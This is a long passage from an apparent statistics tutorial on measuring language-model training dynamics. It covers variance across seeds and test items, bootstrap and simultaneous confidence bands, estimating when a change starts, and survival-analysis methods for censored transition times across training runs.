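Earlier work on similar models can suggest suitable windows. Another option is to use one seed to choose the windows and the rest to test for a change. This leaves one fewer seed for the test, and going from five to four raises the *t* multiplier from 2.78 to 3.18. A wide gap between the windows also helps, because most runs will then have finished changing before the later window begins, even if they change at somewhat different steps.

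A researcher who has to search for the dividing step can include the search in a sign-flip test. For each candidate step, the researcher computes every run's before–after difference and averages these over the runs. The test statistic is the largest absolute average. The researcher then repeats the search for every possible assignment of plus and minus signs to the runs, applying each run's sign to its differences at all steps. This accounts for the choice of step if each run's whole set of differences is jointly symmetric around zero when nothing changes. *Inference on Quantile Processes with a Finite Number of Clusters* (Hagemann, 2023) proves a similar result for flipping the signs of entire curves. Because its basic test is one-sided, it works with as few as five clusters if each cluster provides its own estimate of the curve. The two-sided search needs at least six runs to reach the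 5% level, and it requires the researcher to list the candidate steps before looking at the results.

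## Resampling seeds and test items together, and bands around a whole curve

An interval computed from one number per run accounts for the choice of seeds but not the choice of test sentences, which all the runs share. A claim about grammatical number in general, rather than in one test set, needs an interval that accounts for both.

### Three parts of the error

The results at one checkpoint can be arranged in a table with a row for each run, a column for each sentence, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. Statisticians call this design crossed, because every run is tested on every sentence. Scores are not independent within a row, because they share a network, or within a column, because they share a sentence.

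The model used earlier for initial weights and data order also fits here. The score of run *i* on sentence *j* is

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ.

Here *a*ᵢ is the run's advantage on all sentences, *b*ⱼ is how much easier the sentence is for all runs, and *c*ᵢⱼ is peculiar to this run on this sentence. Let *σ*ₛ², *σ*ₜ² and *σ*ₛₜ² be their variances. With *R* runs and *n* sentences, the variance of the overall average is

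*σ*ₛ²/*R* + *σ*ₜ²/*n* + *σ*ₛₜ²/(*Rn*).

The variance has a seed part, an item part and an interaction part. Adding test sentences shrinks the item and interaction parts but not the seed part, and adding runs does not shrink the item part.

Suppose average accuracy is 90%, so a single cell has a variance of 0.09. Suppose also that seeds contribute 0.0004 of this (a standard deviation of two percentage points between runs), sentences contribute 0.05, and the interaction between them contributes 0.0396.

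| Runs | Sentences | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.28 |

Treating the 5,000 cells of the first design as independent would give 0.42 points, little more than a third of the correct value. The formula also works for a change between two checkpoints if each cell holds the change in the score. Differences in difficulty between sentences then add no error if they stay constant, but differences in how much the sentences gain still do.

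Seeds can act mainly through their interaction with test items. In Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, seeds changed which images a network got wrong but hardly changed how many. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examined the cause in eight of the largest PolyPythias runs, at ten checkpoints each. When a model prefers the right answer by only a small margin, a slight shift in its probabilities can change its choice. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the margin had a correlation of −0.57 with the noise between seeds, so items with smaller margins tended to be noisier. Many items probably have small margins during a transition, which would make the interaction largest at the checkpoints a researcher needs to date the change.

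Either seeds or test items can be the larger source of uncertainty. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret video, ran one model with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points, but it warns that these leave out item sampling, the dominant source of uncertainty. The seeds affected only how the finished model produced its answers, and little could vary because the model always chose its most probable word. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, each seed was a new fine-tuning run, and training added more noise than item sampling did.

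### Resampling rows and columns

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) studies crossed data on a much larger scale, using 100 million Netflix film ratings in which many customers rate the same film and each customer rates many films. Resampling single ratings as if they were independent understates the films' contribution to the variance of the average by a factor of about 56,200 and the customers' by about 646. The remedy is to draw customers with replacement, separately draw films with replacement, and keep the ratings that the drawn customers gave to the drawn films.

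When both numbers are large, this method overestimates the variance, because it gets the row and column parts nearly right but counts the interaction about three times. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method from a very broad class estimates this variance without bias, even for a complete table. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) extended the method to any number of crossed factors. If a researcher also scored every run and sentence under several prompt wordings, resampling all three factors would count the three-way interaction about seven times. The excess is harmless if the interaction is a small part of the total, as it usually is when each factor has many levels.

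With few runs, a second error works in the opposite direction. The ordinary bootstrap underestimates variance in small samples, and the same happens when this method resamples rows, so with five runs it captures on average only 80% of the seed part of the variance. In the example with five runs and 1,000 sentences, the two errors happen to nearly cancel, and the bootstrap gives a standard error of 1.16 points instead of 1.17. With a million sentences, the interaction is negligible and only the underestimate remains.

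### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues apply the same scheme to language models. They trained 25 runs of BERT, an early Google language model, with different initial weights and data orders. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, starts from the table of every run's answers to every test item:

1. Draw as many seeds as there are runs, with replacement.
2. Draw as many test items as there are in the test set, with replacement, and use this one draw for all the seeds.
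3. Compute the measure for each drawn seed on the drawn items, and average over the seeds.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, for example 1,000 times, and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

To compare two procedures, the researcher computes the difference between them in every resample. In a paired design, each model in one group has a partner in the other, such as the same run before and after extra training, or an early and a late checkpoint from the same run. The researcher then uses the same drawn seeds and items for both groups. In an unpaired design, such as two sets of runs trained from scratch, the researcher draws seeds separately for each group but still uses the same items for both. The one-sided p-value is the share of resamples in which the difference has the opposite sign from the claimed difference.

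If the second procedure is a single published model, the researcher cannot resample its seeds, so Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the first procedure only and reporting where the single model falls. If each run has several fine-tuning seeds, the researcher averages over them within every resample. The same would work for several probe seeds per checkpoint.

Sellam and colleagues prove that the method is valid in large samples. The theorem requires independent seeds, independent items, scores with finite variance and a measure that is an average over items. The numbers of seeds and items must also grow together in a fixed proportion. The seed and item parts then shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, while the interaction shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*², so counting it three times stops mattering. They conjecture that the result extends to measures that behave like averages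 in large samples, but they do not prove how fast the approximation improves. If the number of seeds stays at five while the test set grows, the theorem does not apply.

### Two training methods with 25 seeds each

Sellam and colleagues used the unpaired version to study gender bias in models that identify which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a model's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the share of women in that occupation in US statistics. A correlation of zero means the model's predictions do not follow the statistics.

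They compared two ways to reduce the bias, both using text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. One method gave existing models 50,000 further steps on such text, and the other trained new models on it from the beginning. With 25 seeds for each method, the average bias was 0.256 for further training and 0.192 for training from scratch. The evidence for a difference depends on what the researcher resamples:

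| Resampled | One-sided p-value | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 | New seeds would show the difference on these 60 occupations |
| Occupations only | 0.053 | These 50 models would show it on new occupations |
| Both | 0.132 | New seeds would show it on new occupations |

All three results come from the same data. The first p-value is valid if the claim is only about these 60 occupations. For a claim about gender bias in general, the occupations are a small sample, and running more seeds would not add occupations to it.

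The last p-value may be too high. If the differences are normally distributed, the three p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027, 0.041 and 0.057. Resampling seeds alone and resampling occupations alone each count the interaction variance once, while resampling both counts it about three times. Subtracting the first two variances from the third therefore estimates the interaction variance. Removing the two extra counts from the third variance leaves a standard error of about 0.04 and a p-value of about 0.06, which is still above 0.05. This calculation is rough because the measure is a correlation rather than an average, and because the p-value of 0.005 comes from five of 1,000 resamples.

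Pairing also made it much easier to compare bias before and after further training. Bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 among the original 25 models, and the values for the further-trained models overlapped with this range. But each further-trained model had started from one of the originals, so the researchers could compare it with that original. Average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261, with *p* = 0.001 after resampling both seeds and occupations.

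### What this means for five seeds

If the unpaired comparison had used five seeds per method instead of 25, the standard error from seeds alone would have grown from 0.027 to about 0.061, nearly as large as the difference. The p-value would typically have risen from 0.005 to about 0.13, even without accounting for the choice of occupations. The bootstrap works poorly with few seeds, and resampling test items as well as seeds does not fix this.

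A simple alternative keeps the *t* interval and adds the item part. The spread between runs already reflects the seed part and the interaction. To estimate the item part, the researcher resamples only the sentences, keeping all five runs in every resample, and adds the resulting variance to the squared standard error of the runs. In the earlier five-run example, the average rise was 0.12 with a standard error of 0.025. If resampling sentences gives a standard error of 0.010, the combined standard error is √(0.025² + 0.010²), or 0.027. With the multiplier of 2.78, the interval grows from 0.050–0.190 to 0.045–0.195. If the test set were small and resampling sentences gave a standard error of 0.025, the interval would be about 0.02 to 0.22. These intervals are slightly too wide, because the sum counts the interaction twice and applies a multiplier meant for five observations to the sentences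 too.

### From one checkpoint to a whole trajectory

The Multi-Bootstrap extends to trajectories with little extra work:

1. Draw runs with replacement, and take each drawn run's whole trajectory.
2. Draw the test items once, and use them for every run and every checkpoint.
3. Recompute the measure at every checkpoint for each drawn run, and average over the runs to get one curve.
4. Repeat many times.

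Resampling whole runs preserves the dependence between checkpoints without having to choose a block length or assume stationarity. Each drawn run keeps all its checkpoints, so a run that learned late also learns late in the resample.

Keeping the same items across checkpoints matters as much. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether estimates of a language model's confidence stay accurate as training continues. Its bootstrap builds the data for every checkpoint from a single sequence of drawn questions, because treating the checkpoints' data as independent would exaggerate significance. In a learning curve, drawing items separately for each checkpoint would make an average over 20 checkpoints look too precise, because independent item errors would cancel. It would also make the difference between two neighbouring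 checkpoints look too uncertain, because the shared difficulty of the items would no longer cancel.

*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that resampling rows and columns is valid for whole families of averages at once, and for smooth functions of them, as the numbers of rows and columns grow. This supports using the method for a curve, but again only with many seeds, which public data rarely provide. For example, only five of the 25 runs in the BERT collection include intermediate checkpoints, with 28 each.

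### A band for the whole curve

The shaded region around a learning curve is usually a pointwise band, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the average at each checkpoint. It contains the true value at any one checkpoint 95% of the time, but the entire true curve much less often. If the errors are normal and those at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, a pointwise band over 143 checkpoints contains the whole curve only about 10% of the time. With a correlation of 0.99, it does so about 70% of the time.

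A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the whole curve with the stated probability. The researcher builds it from the resampled curves:

1. Compute their standard deviation at each checkpoint, which serves as the standard error.
2. For each resampled curve, divide its distance from the original average curve by the standard error at every checkpoint, and keep only the largest absolute value.
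3. Find the number *c* that 95% of these largest values do not exceed.
4. Draw the band *c* standard errors above and below the original curve.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use the same idea to compare many pairs of language models at once. They estimate how the differences between models correlate across test items, then simulate normal variables with those correlations instead of resampling. For 110 to 210 comparisons, their multipliers are between 3.3 and 3.5. They hold the set of prompts fixed, so their intervals account for the choice of items but not the choice of prompts. If a prompt's wording makes every item easier, adding items doesn't remove the shift in the score, just as it doesn't remove the effect of a seed in the formula above.

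The multiplier for a learning curve depends on how strongly the checkpoints are correlated. For 143 checkpoints with normal errors, it is about 3.6 if they are independent, 3.4 if neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, and 2.8 if the correlation is 0.99. A pointwise band is right for a checkpoint that the researcher chose in advance. Statements about a curve's shape, such as a rise followed by a dip and a recovery, involve many checkpoints, so they need the wider band.

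These multipliers assume many runs. With only five runs, the bootstrap will put *c* too low. The simplest safe method is to divide the 5% error rate equally among the checkpoints and use *t* multipliers. For five runs, the multiplier is 4.0 for three checkpoints, 5.6 for ten and about 11.5 for all 154. A band that wide is rarely informative, so a small study does better with a few checkpoints or windows fixed in advance.

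### The first significant checkpoint

Researchers often date a change by testing every checkpoint against a baseline and reporting the first that differs significantly as its start. This date depends on the power of the test as well as on the network.

Suppose probe accuracy is 50% until step 10,000 and then rises by half a percentage point every 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation of five points between runs. The average rise then reaches the threshold of an ordinary 5% *t*-test at these steps:

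| Runs | Rise needed, in points | Step at which the average rise reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2 | 22,400 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 17,200 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 14,100 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 12,000 |

The learning process is the same in all four studies, but its estimated start moves by more than 10,000 steps. Two features that start developing at the same step will also seem to develop in sequence if a researcher measures one with less noise. A simultaneous band prevents most false alarms before the true start, but its higher threshold makes the estimated start even later.

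Bootstrapping the date does not solve this problem. If a researcher with five runs finds the first significant checkpoint in each resample, the interval describes how much that checkpoint varies across studies of the same size, so it will tend to surround step 22,400 rather than step 10,000.

### The same problem in brain recordings

Neuroscientists have argued about this rule for years. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) record brain activity from outside the head many times per second. Researchers use them to study how soon after an image appears the brain's responses to two kinds of image start to differ.

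Their usual method, the cluster-based permutation test, compares the two conditions at every time point and joins neighbouring points that pass a threshold into clusters. It adds up the test statistics in each cluster, then compares each sum with the largest sums from random relabellings of the data. Each cluster gets one p-value, so a significant result means that the conditions differ somewhere, but it doesn't establish when the difference starts. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data …*, warned that many researchers nevertheless report the edge of the cluster as the onset.

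Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, tested how far off such onsets are. In 10,000 simulated experiments, a signal began 160 milliseconds after the image, peaked at 250 and ended at 342. Each experiment had 50 trials with the signal and 50 with noise only. The delay in the table is the median error:

| Method | Delay, in ms | Average size of error, in ms | Onsets that were too early |
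|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point algorithm | 24 | 25 | 5.6% |
| Cluster sums | 34 | 34 | 0.3% |
| Largest statistic | 44 | 46 | 1.5% |
| False discovery rate | 22 | 49 | 32.3% |

The third method uses the same technique as a simultaneous band. Of the four, it best controls false alarms at individual time points, but it also has the longest delay. The last method limits the expected share of false findings among the significant points. It looks accurate when judged by its median, but it is often far too early.

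More trials reduced the delay, as more runs do in the learning-curve example. For cluster sums, it fell from 34 milliseconds with 50 trials to 18 with 150. Rousselet also dated the onset separately in each of 20 participants and took the median. Adding participants made the results vary much less from one experiment to the next, but the delay was still 34 milliseconds. Similarly, a researcher who dates each run by its first significant checkpoint and averages over many seeds may get a precise but late answer.

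The estimated onset was too early in more than 20% of cases in Sassenhagen and Draschkow's simulation, but in only 0.3% of cases in Rousselet's when he used cluster sums. The difference may arise because Sassenhagen and Draschkow used noise from a real participant and clusters that extended over several electrodes, while Rousselet simulated one electrode. Both found that estimated onsets were typically late.

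Rousselet also objects to the rule's logic. A row of non-significant results does not show that there was no effect. Nor does a significant result after a non-significant one show that the two time points differ, which would require testing the difference between them.

Practice has partly changed. In 2016, *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* bootstrapped confidence intervals for cluster onsets. The documentation of FieldTrip, a widely used software package for brain recordings, now advises against reporting a significant cluster "between time point A and B". In 2026, *Temporal Dynamics of Sensitivity to Second-Order Facial Relations* used cluster tests only as complementary evidence, because they do not give precise onsets.

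### Better ways to date a rise

Rousselet prefers change-point algorithms, which estimate an onset directly. Using them still requires separate evidence that an effect exists and, for a training run, one of the confidence sets for breaks described earlier. Rousselet also computes intervals for group onsets by resampling participants and then trials within each participant. Resampling items separately within each run would be wrong for language models, because all runs share the same test items, whereas each participant has separate trials. Each resample should instead use one draw of items for all runs.

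Comparing two groups can remove the delay. In Rousselet's simulations with 20 participants per group, the estimated difference in onset was unbiased because both groups had the same delay. For two training procedures to have the same delay, they need equal numbers of runs and items, similar noise, and curves that rise at similar rates. If the curve rises more gradually under one procedure, its first significant checkpoint will come later even if learning starts at the same step.

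Another solution is to estimate when the curve reaches a given level instead of when it begins to rise. The researcher chooses a meaningful level before looking at the results, such as 55% accuracy, and reports every step at which the simultaneous band contains it. If the average curve crosses 55% once, these steps include the crossing whenever the band contains the true curve. In the example above, the curve reaches 55% at step 20,000. A band of plus or minus three points would typically give an interval from step 14,000 to step 26,000, and four times as many runs would narrow it to about 17,000 to 23,000. More data therefore make the estimate more precise without moving it towards the start of training. The interval applies to the average curve, and individual runs may cross the same level much earlier or later.

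## Transition times that vary between seeds, and runs that never change

Average accuracy across runs can be 55% at step 20,000 even if no run is near 55%, because some runs may have changed long before and others not yet. Measuring how abruptly runs change and how much their timing varies requires a transition time for each run, which is the step at which it first meets a stated criterion. Some runs never meet it, and leaving them out distorts the results.

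### A smooth average of sudden changes

Suppose probe accuracy jumps from 50% to 90% in a single step in each of five runs, at steps 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000:

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 8,000 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 58 |
| 16,000 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 66 |
| 32,000 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 74 |
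| 64,000 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 82 |
| 128,000 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

No run ever has an accuracy between 50% and 90%, but the average accuracy rises eight points with every doubling of the step number. With many runs, the average at step *t* is 50 + 40*F*(*t*), where *F*(*t*) is the share of runs that have changed by then. The shape of the average curve therefore depends only on when the runs changed, not on how fast each run changed.

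Psychologists met this problem in studies of animal and human learning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. In an example from *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, animals learn abruptly, and those that have not yet learned are equally likely to do so at any time. Their average then follows the same exponential curve that conventional theories of gradual learning predict. Likewise, if every unchanged run has a 5% chance of jumping in each 1,000 steps, the average over runs is an exponential with a time constant of about 19,500 steps, which is almost the same curve used earlier as an example of smooth learning.

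The slope of the average is the average of the runs' slopes, so at any moment at least one run is rising at least as fast as the average. A sudden rise in the average therefore means that at least one run rose suddenly, but a gradual rise can come either from runs that all rise gradually or from runs that jump at different times. The spread between runs helps to distinguish these two cases. When half the runs have jumped by 40 points, the standard deviation across runs is 20 points, whereas runs that all rise gradually together differ very little. Plotting each run separately also shows the difference.

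### Two groups of outcomes

A similar effect appears in plots of performance against model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to count and to add, using 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. They then tested the models on longer sequences than those in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded.

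They then plotted accuracy against model size separately for each seed number. In the counting task, accuracy jumped suddenly at one size for seed 93 and rose in a nearly straight line for seed 205. These were the most extreme of the 250 curves, but they show how misleading one run per size can be. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. Each curve is therefore close to a series of independent draws, and it jumps wherever one draw comes from the failing group and the next from the successful one.

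The share of runs that succeed and the average performance of those runs together describe such results better than a single overall average. In the addition task, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain model size, while both of these measures mostly changed gradually. In the counting task, average accuracy across all runs fell and then recovered as the networks became wider. The successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came entirely from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

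The researchers found the same split in a larger model. They made 80 versions of the 500-million-weight Qwen2.5, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some versions scored near 0% because they failed to produce valid answers, and the others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. All 80 versions of a model three times as large scored around the guessing level or above. These versions shared most of their starting weights, so they probably differed less than 80 runs trained from scratch would have.

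A pass-or-fail score can make a smooth range of abilities look like two groups. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the probability the models gave to correct answers, which varies continuously. The MMLU results still formed separate groups, and a test rejected a single-peaked distribution with *p* < 0.001. The distribution of loss on the training text had a single peak.

### Dating a capability in 50 Pythia runs

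While Zhao and colleagues compared runs at the end of training, Baherwani and colleagues looked for the moment of change in the 50 Pythia runs described earlier. Their criterion uses a single text, which in the repetition task is a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last token. The model succeeds if its most probable next token is correct.

For each run, they first tested the final checkpoint. If it failed, they recorded that the capability had not emerged. If it succeeded, they used binary search to find the change. They tested the middle checkpoint, continued in the earlier half if it succeeded or the later half if it failed, and repeated this until two neighbouring checkpoints remained. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. This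 is direct evidence of abrupt change in single runs, although each change could have taken up to 1,000 steps.

The results depend on the chosen text. Baherwani and colleagues used only one because the transition time differed between texts within the same run. All ten of the largest models learned to repeat that text, but a follow-up with several texts included only the seeds that succeeded on every text, and its table lists seven of the ten. The claim that "all ten seeds learn to copy" is therefore false for the wider set. For a claim about a general ability, a researcher can define the transition as the step at which a run succeeds on, say, 80% of a large set of texts.

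### When a capability does not last

Binary search works only if a run that has gained a capability never loses it. Baherwani and colleagues state this assumption and report that it held in their runs. It may not hold for other measures. The average accuracy of the smaller Pythia models falls for part of training, so they must lose some correct answers.

Suppose a run succeeds from step 20,000 to step 40,000, fails until step 90,000 and then succeeds for good. It fails at the middle checkpoint, step 66,000, so the search moves to the later half and dates the change to step 90,000. If the run had instead failed only between steps 80,000 and 90,000, the search would have moved to the earlier half, dated the change to step 20,000 and missed the later failure. A run that loses the capability shortly before the end counts as one that never had it.

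Testing every checkpoint avoids these errors, but the researcher still has to define the transition time. Using the first checkpoint that crosses the threshold makes the result sensitive to noise. If a measure's true value stays two standard deviations below the threshold for 40 checkpoints, and the noise is independent, the probability of at least one false crossing is 60%. Requiring three crossings in a row cuts this to less than 0.1%, though it protects much less against correlated noise. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) requires accuracy of at least 50% at three or more consecutive checkpoints, and also tries windows of five and ten.

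Software for learning experiments published by MIT uses a stricter definition, which dates learning to the first trial from which the subject performs better than chance for the rest of the experiment, with at least 95% certainty. Under this definition, a late lapse moves the transition time to a much later step, and a longer experiment can change the transition time. If runs often lose what they have learned, recording both the learning and the loss is better. *Nonparametric Estimation of Transition Intensities in Interval‐Censored Markov Multistate Models Without Loops* provides an estimator that would suit a sequence of "not learned", "learned" and "lost", as long as no run learns the same thing twice.

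### Transition times as censored data

Suppose a researcher trains a model with ten different seeds and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Eight runs first meet the criterion at steps 6,000, 9,000, 14,000, 21,000, 33,000, 48,000, 70,000 and 104,000. The other two have not met it by step 143,000.

None of these transition times is known exactly. The first run changed somewhere between steps 5,000 and 6,000, so its transition time is interval-censored. The last two runs had not changed by step 143,000, so their times are right-censored. They might have changed at step 150,000 or never, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Medical studies with regular check-ups produce the same kind of data, and *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data* (Turnbull, 1976) describes how to analyse it.

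The range between two checkpoints is certain to contain the transition only if the measure has no noise and does not fall back. If the transition is dated with a test for a break within the run, the test's confidence set gives a similar range, but it may not contain the true date.

### Dropping failed runs

Researchers often average only the transition times they observed. In the example, the median of the eight successful runs is 27,000 steps. The median of all ten runs is 40,500 steps if we count the two failed runs as transitioning later than the others.

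*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows why, in the full population of seeds, the median transition time of successful seeds can never be later than the median for all seeds. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of all seeds that change by step *t*, and let *τ* be the last step of training. Half of the successful seeds have changed when *F*(*t*) reaches *F*(*τ*)/2. If 80% of seeds succeed, their median is the 40th percentile of all seeds. If only 30% succeed, it is the 15th percentile, and the true median for all seeds lies beyond the end of training or doesn't exist.

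Leaving out failed runs also distorts comparisons between conditions, because the share of runs that fail usually differs between them. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained small transformers to remember which value belonged to which of *K* names. Among successful runs, the median training time grew in proportion to *K*^2.58 in one implementation and *K*^2.12 in another. They warn that counting the failures could raise or lower these exponents.

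The same bias may affect the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that larger models learn earlier on average. Only the smaller sizes had failed runs, so leaving out those runs would make small models appear to learn earlier than they do. The true difference would then be larger than the plotted one, so the conclusion still holds.

Excluding runs is more defensible if they failed for a reason unrelated to the claim, but readers still need to see them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models that differed only in seed, and three did not converge. The paper separates those three because they predicted text poorly, a criterion fixed before any interpretability measure was calculated, and it reports all eight. A claim about the other five then applies only to runs that converge, and the share of runs that converge is uncertain. With five of eight converging, the 95% interval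 for that share is 24% to 91%.

### Intervals when eight of ten runs change

The first result to report is the share of the ten runs that changed, with an exact interval. For eight of ten, the 95% interval is 0.44 to 0.97. If the true share were 0.44, eight or more runs would change in only 2.5% of ten-run studies, and if it were 0.97, eight or fewer would change in only 2.5%. The interval applies to changes within 143,000 steps, since more seeds could change in a longer run.

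The calculation needs ten independent runs. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, the variance in success rates across 24 seeds was nine times what independent runs would produce. Pooling runs from several settings that share seed numbers can therefore make the interval much too narrow.

An interval for the median transition time requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. By definition, a run is equally likely to change before or after the median, so among ten runs, the number that change before it behaves like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. The range from the 2nd to the 9th ordered value misses the median only if at most one run or at least nine runs change before it. This has probability 22/1,024, so the coverage is about 98%.

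Failed runs can be included by placing them last in the order. The 2nd run changed between steps 8,000 and 9,000, and the 9th had not changed by step 143,000, so the interval starts at step 8,000 and has no upper limit within training. Cancer trials with few deaths have the same problem, and *Cancer patient survival can be parametrized to improve trial precision* notes that they usually report such a limit as "not reached".

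The range from the 3rd to the 8th value ends within training, running from step 13,000 to step 104,000, but its coverage is only 89%. Even a range from step 0 to the 8th value has a coverage of 94.5%, so these ten runs cannot give a 95% interval of this type with an upper limit. The interval for the share of seeds that change by the end of training leads to the same conclusion. It includes values below one half, and if fewer than half of all seeds change by then, the median transition time lies beyond the end of training.

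More runs help. With 20, the range from the 6th to the 15th transition time has 96% coverage of the median, and it has an upper end as long as at least 15 runs make the transition.

The cancer study's remedy is to fit a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, which gives usable intervals with fewer patients. This is risky for training runs because a standard Weibull distribution assumes that every run eventually changes, and the data contain no evidence about what happens after the last step.

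A run that never changes has no finite transition time, so a researcher can't simply average the transition times. They can instead average the number of steps each run spent unchanged, counting all 143,000 steps for runs that never changed. In the example, this average is 59,100 steps. It is well defined, but it can be compared only between studies that train for the same number of steps.

### Runs of different lengths

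Training runs often stop at different steps, for example because a researcher ran extra seeds only until shortly after the expected change. The Kaplan–Meier estimator handles right-censored times of this kind. As *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains for artificial joints, the probability of lasting until a given day is the probability of lasting through the first day, times the probability of lasting through the second day after surviving the first, and so on. For training runs, the estimated share still unchanged at step *t* is

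*S*(*t*) = Π (1 − *d*ⱼ/*r*ⱼ), multiplying over all steps up to *t* at which a run changes,

where *d*ⱼ is the number of runs that change at that step and *r*ⱼ is the number that were unchanged and still in training just before it.

Suppose the two unchanged runs in the example had stopped at step 25,000. By then, four of ten runs had changed, so the estimated share still unchanged is 60%. At step 33,000, one of the four unchanged runs still in training changes, which lowers the estimate to 60% × 3/4, or 45%. The estimated median is the step at which the curve first reaches 50% or less, here 33,000. Dropping the short runs would give a median of 27,000, and assuming that they would never have changed would give 40,500.

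The estimator assumes that the stopped runs would have behaved like those that continued. This is reasonable if the researcher fixed the stopping step in advance, but if the researcher stopped runs because they looked unlikely to learn, the estimate is too optimistic about how many runs learn. If every run goes to the end of training, the estimate is just the share of runs that have not changed.

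Software usually adds Greenwood's confidence intervals to a Kaplan–Meier curve. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* warns that Greenwood's method underestimates the variance. With ten complete runs, the exact interval for a proportion at a step chosen in advance is a safer choice.

### Checkpoints at different steps

The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that the time of each observed change is known exactly. If a researcher dates a change to the checkpoint that revealed it, the estimate is too late by half the gap between checkpoints on average. *The Replica Set Method is a Robust, Accurate, and High-Throughput Approach* demonstrated this bias in simulated lifespans of roundworms. The estimated median lifespan was half a day too long with daily inspections and a day and a half too long with inspections every three days.

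Midpoints remove most of this bias but still treat a guess as an exact time. In one simulated setting in *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring*, 95% intervals for three regression coefficients contained the true values between 81% and 97% of the time when the model used the full ranges, but between 0% and 62% of the time when it used midpoints. For Pythia, a midpoint is off by at most 500 steps. But if all ten runs change between steps 1,000 and 2,000, every midpoint is 1,500 and the standard error is zero, even though the true times could differ by almost 1,000 steps.

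Turnbull's estimator uses the ranges themselves. If all runs have the same checkpoints, it is simply the share of runs that have changed by each checkpoint. It becomes useful when the ranges overlap, as they do if some runs have more checkpoints than others. Suppose two runs changed between steps 2,000 and 3,000 and one between 3,000 and 4,000. A fourth run has fewer checkpoints and changed somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000. The algorithm goes as follows:

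1. Start with equal probabilities for the two short ranges, 50% each.
2. Divide the fourth run between them in proportion to these probabilities, half and half.
3. Count the runs in each range, 2.5 and 1.5, and divide by four to get new probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

The next round gives 65.6% and 34.4%, and the rounds converge to two-thirds and one-third, the same ratio as among the three runs with precise ranges. Turnbull proved that probabilities that another round leaves unchanged are the ones that make the data most likely. The estimate doesn't show how transitions are distributed inside each range, because the data contain no information about that. It is valid only if the choice of when to save checkpoints doesn't depend on when a run changes.

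### Which change came first

Researchers often claim that one change precedes another, for example that an attention pattern forms before the ability that relies on it. If timing varies widely between seeds, comparing the average times of the two changes is very inefficient. It is better to subtract one time from the other within each run and then compare the differences across runs.

In this invented example, six runs each acquire feature A and then feature B. The dates are in thousands of steps and come from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The last two rows show what the researcher could have concluded with fewer checkpoints:

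| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5 | 12 | 20 | 31 | 44 | 60 |
| Feature B | 7 | 13 | 23 | 33 | 47 | 62 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Order, checkpoints 5,000 steps apart | A first | unknown | A first | unknown | A first | A first |
| Order, checkpoints 10,000 steps apart | unknown | unknown | A first | unknown | unknown | A first |

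The average dates differ by about 2,200 steps. The differences within runs have a standard error of about 300 steps, and their 95% *t* interval is roughly 1,400 to 3,000 steps. All six differences are positive, so a sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.031. Treating the two sets of dates as independent would give the average difference a standard error of 12,000 steps, and there would seem to be no evidence of an order.

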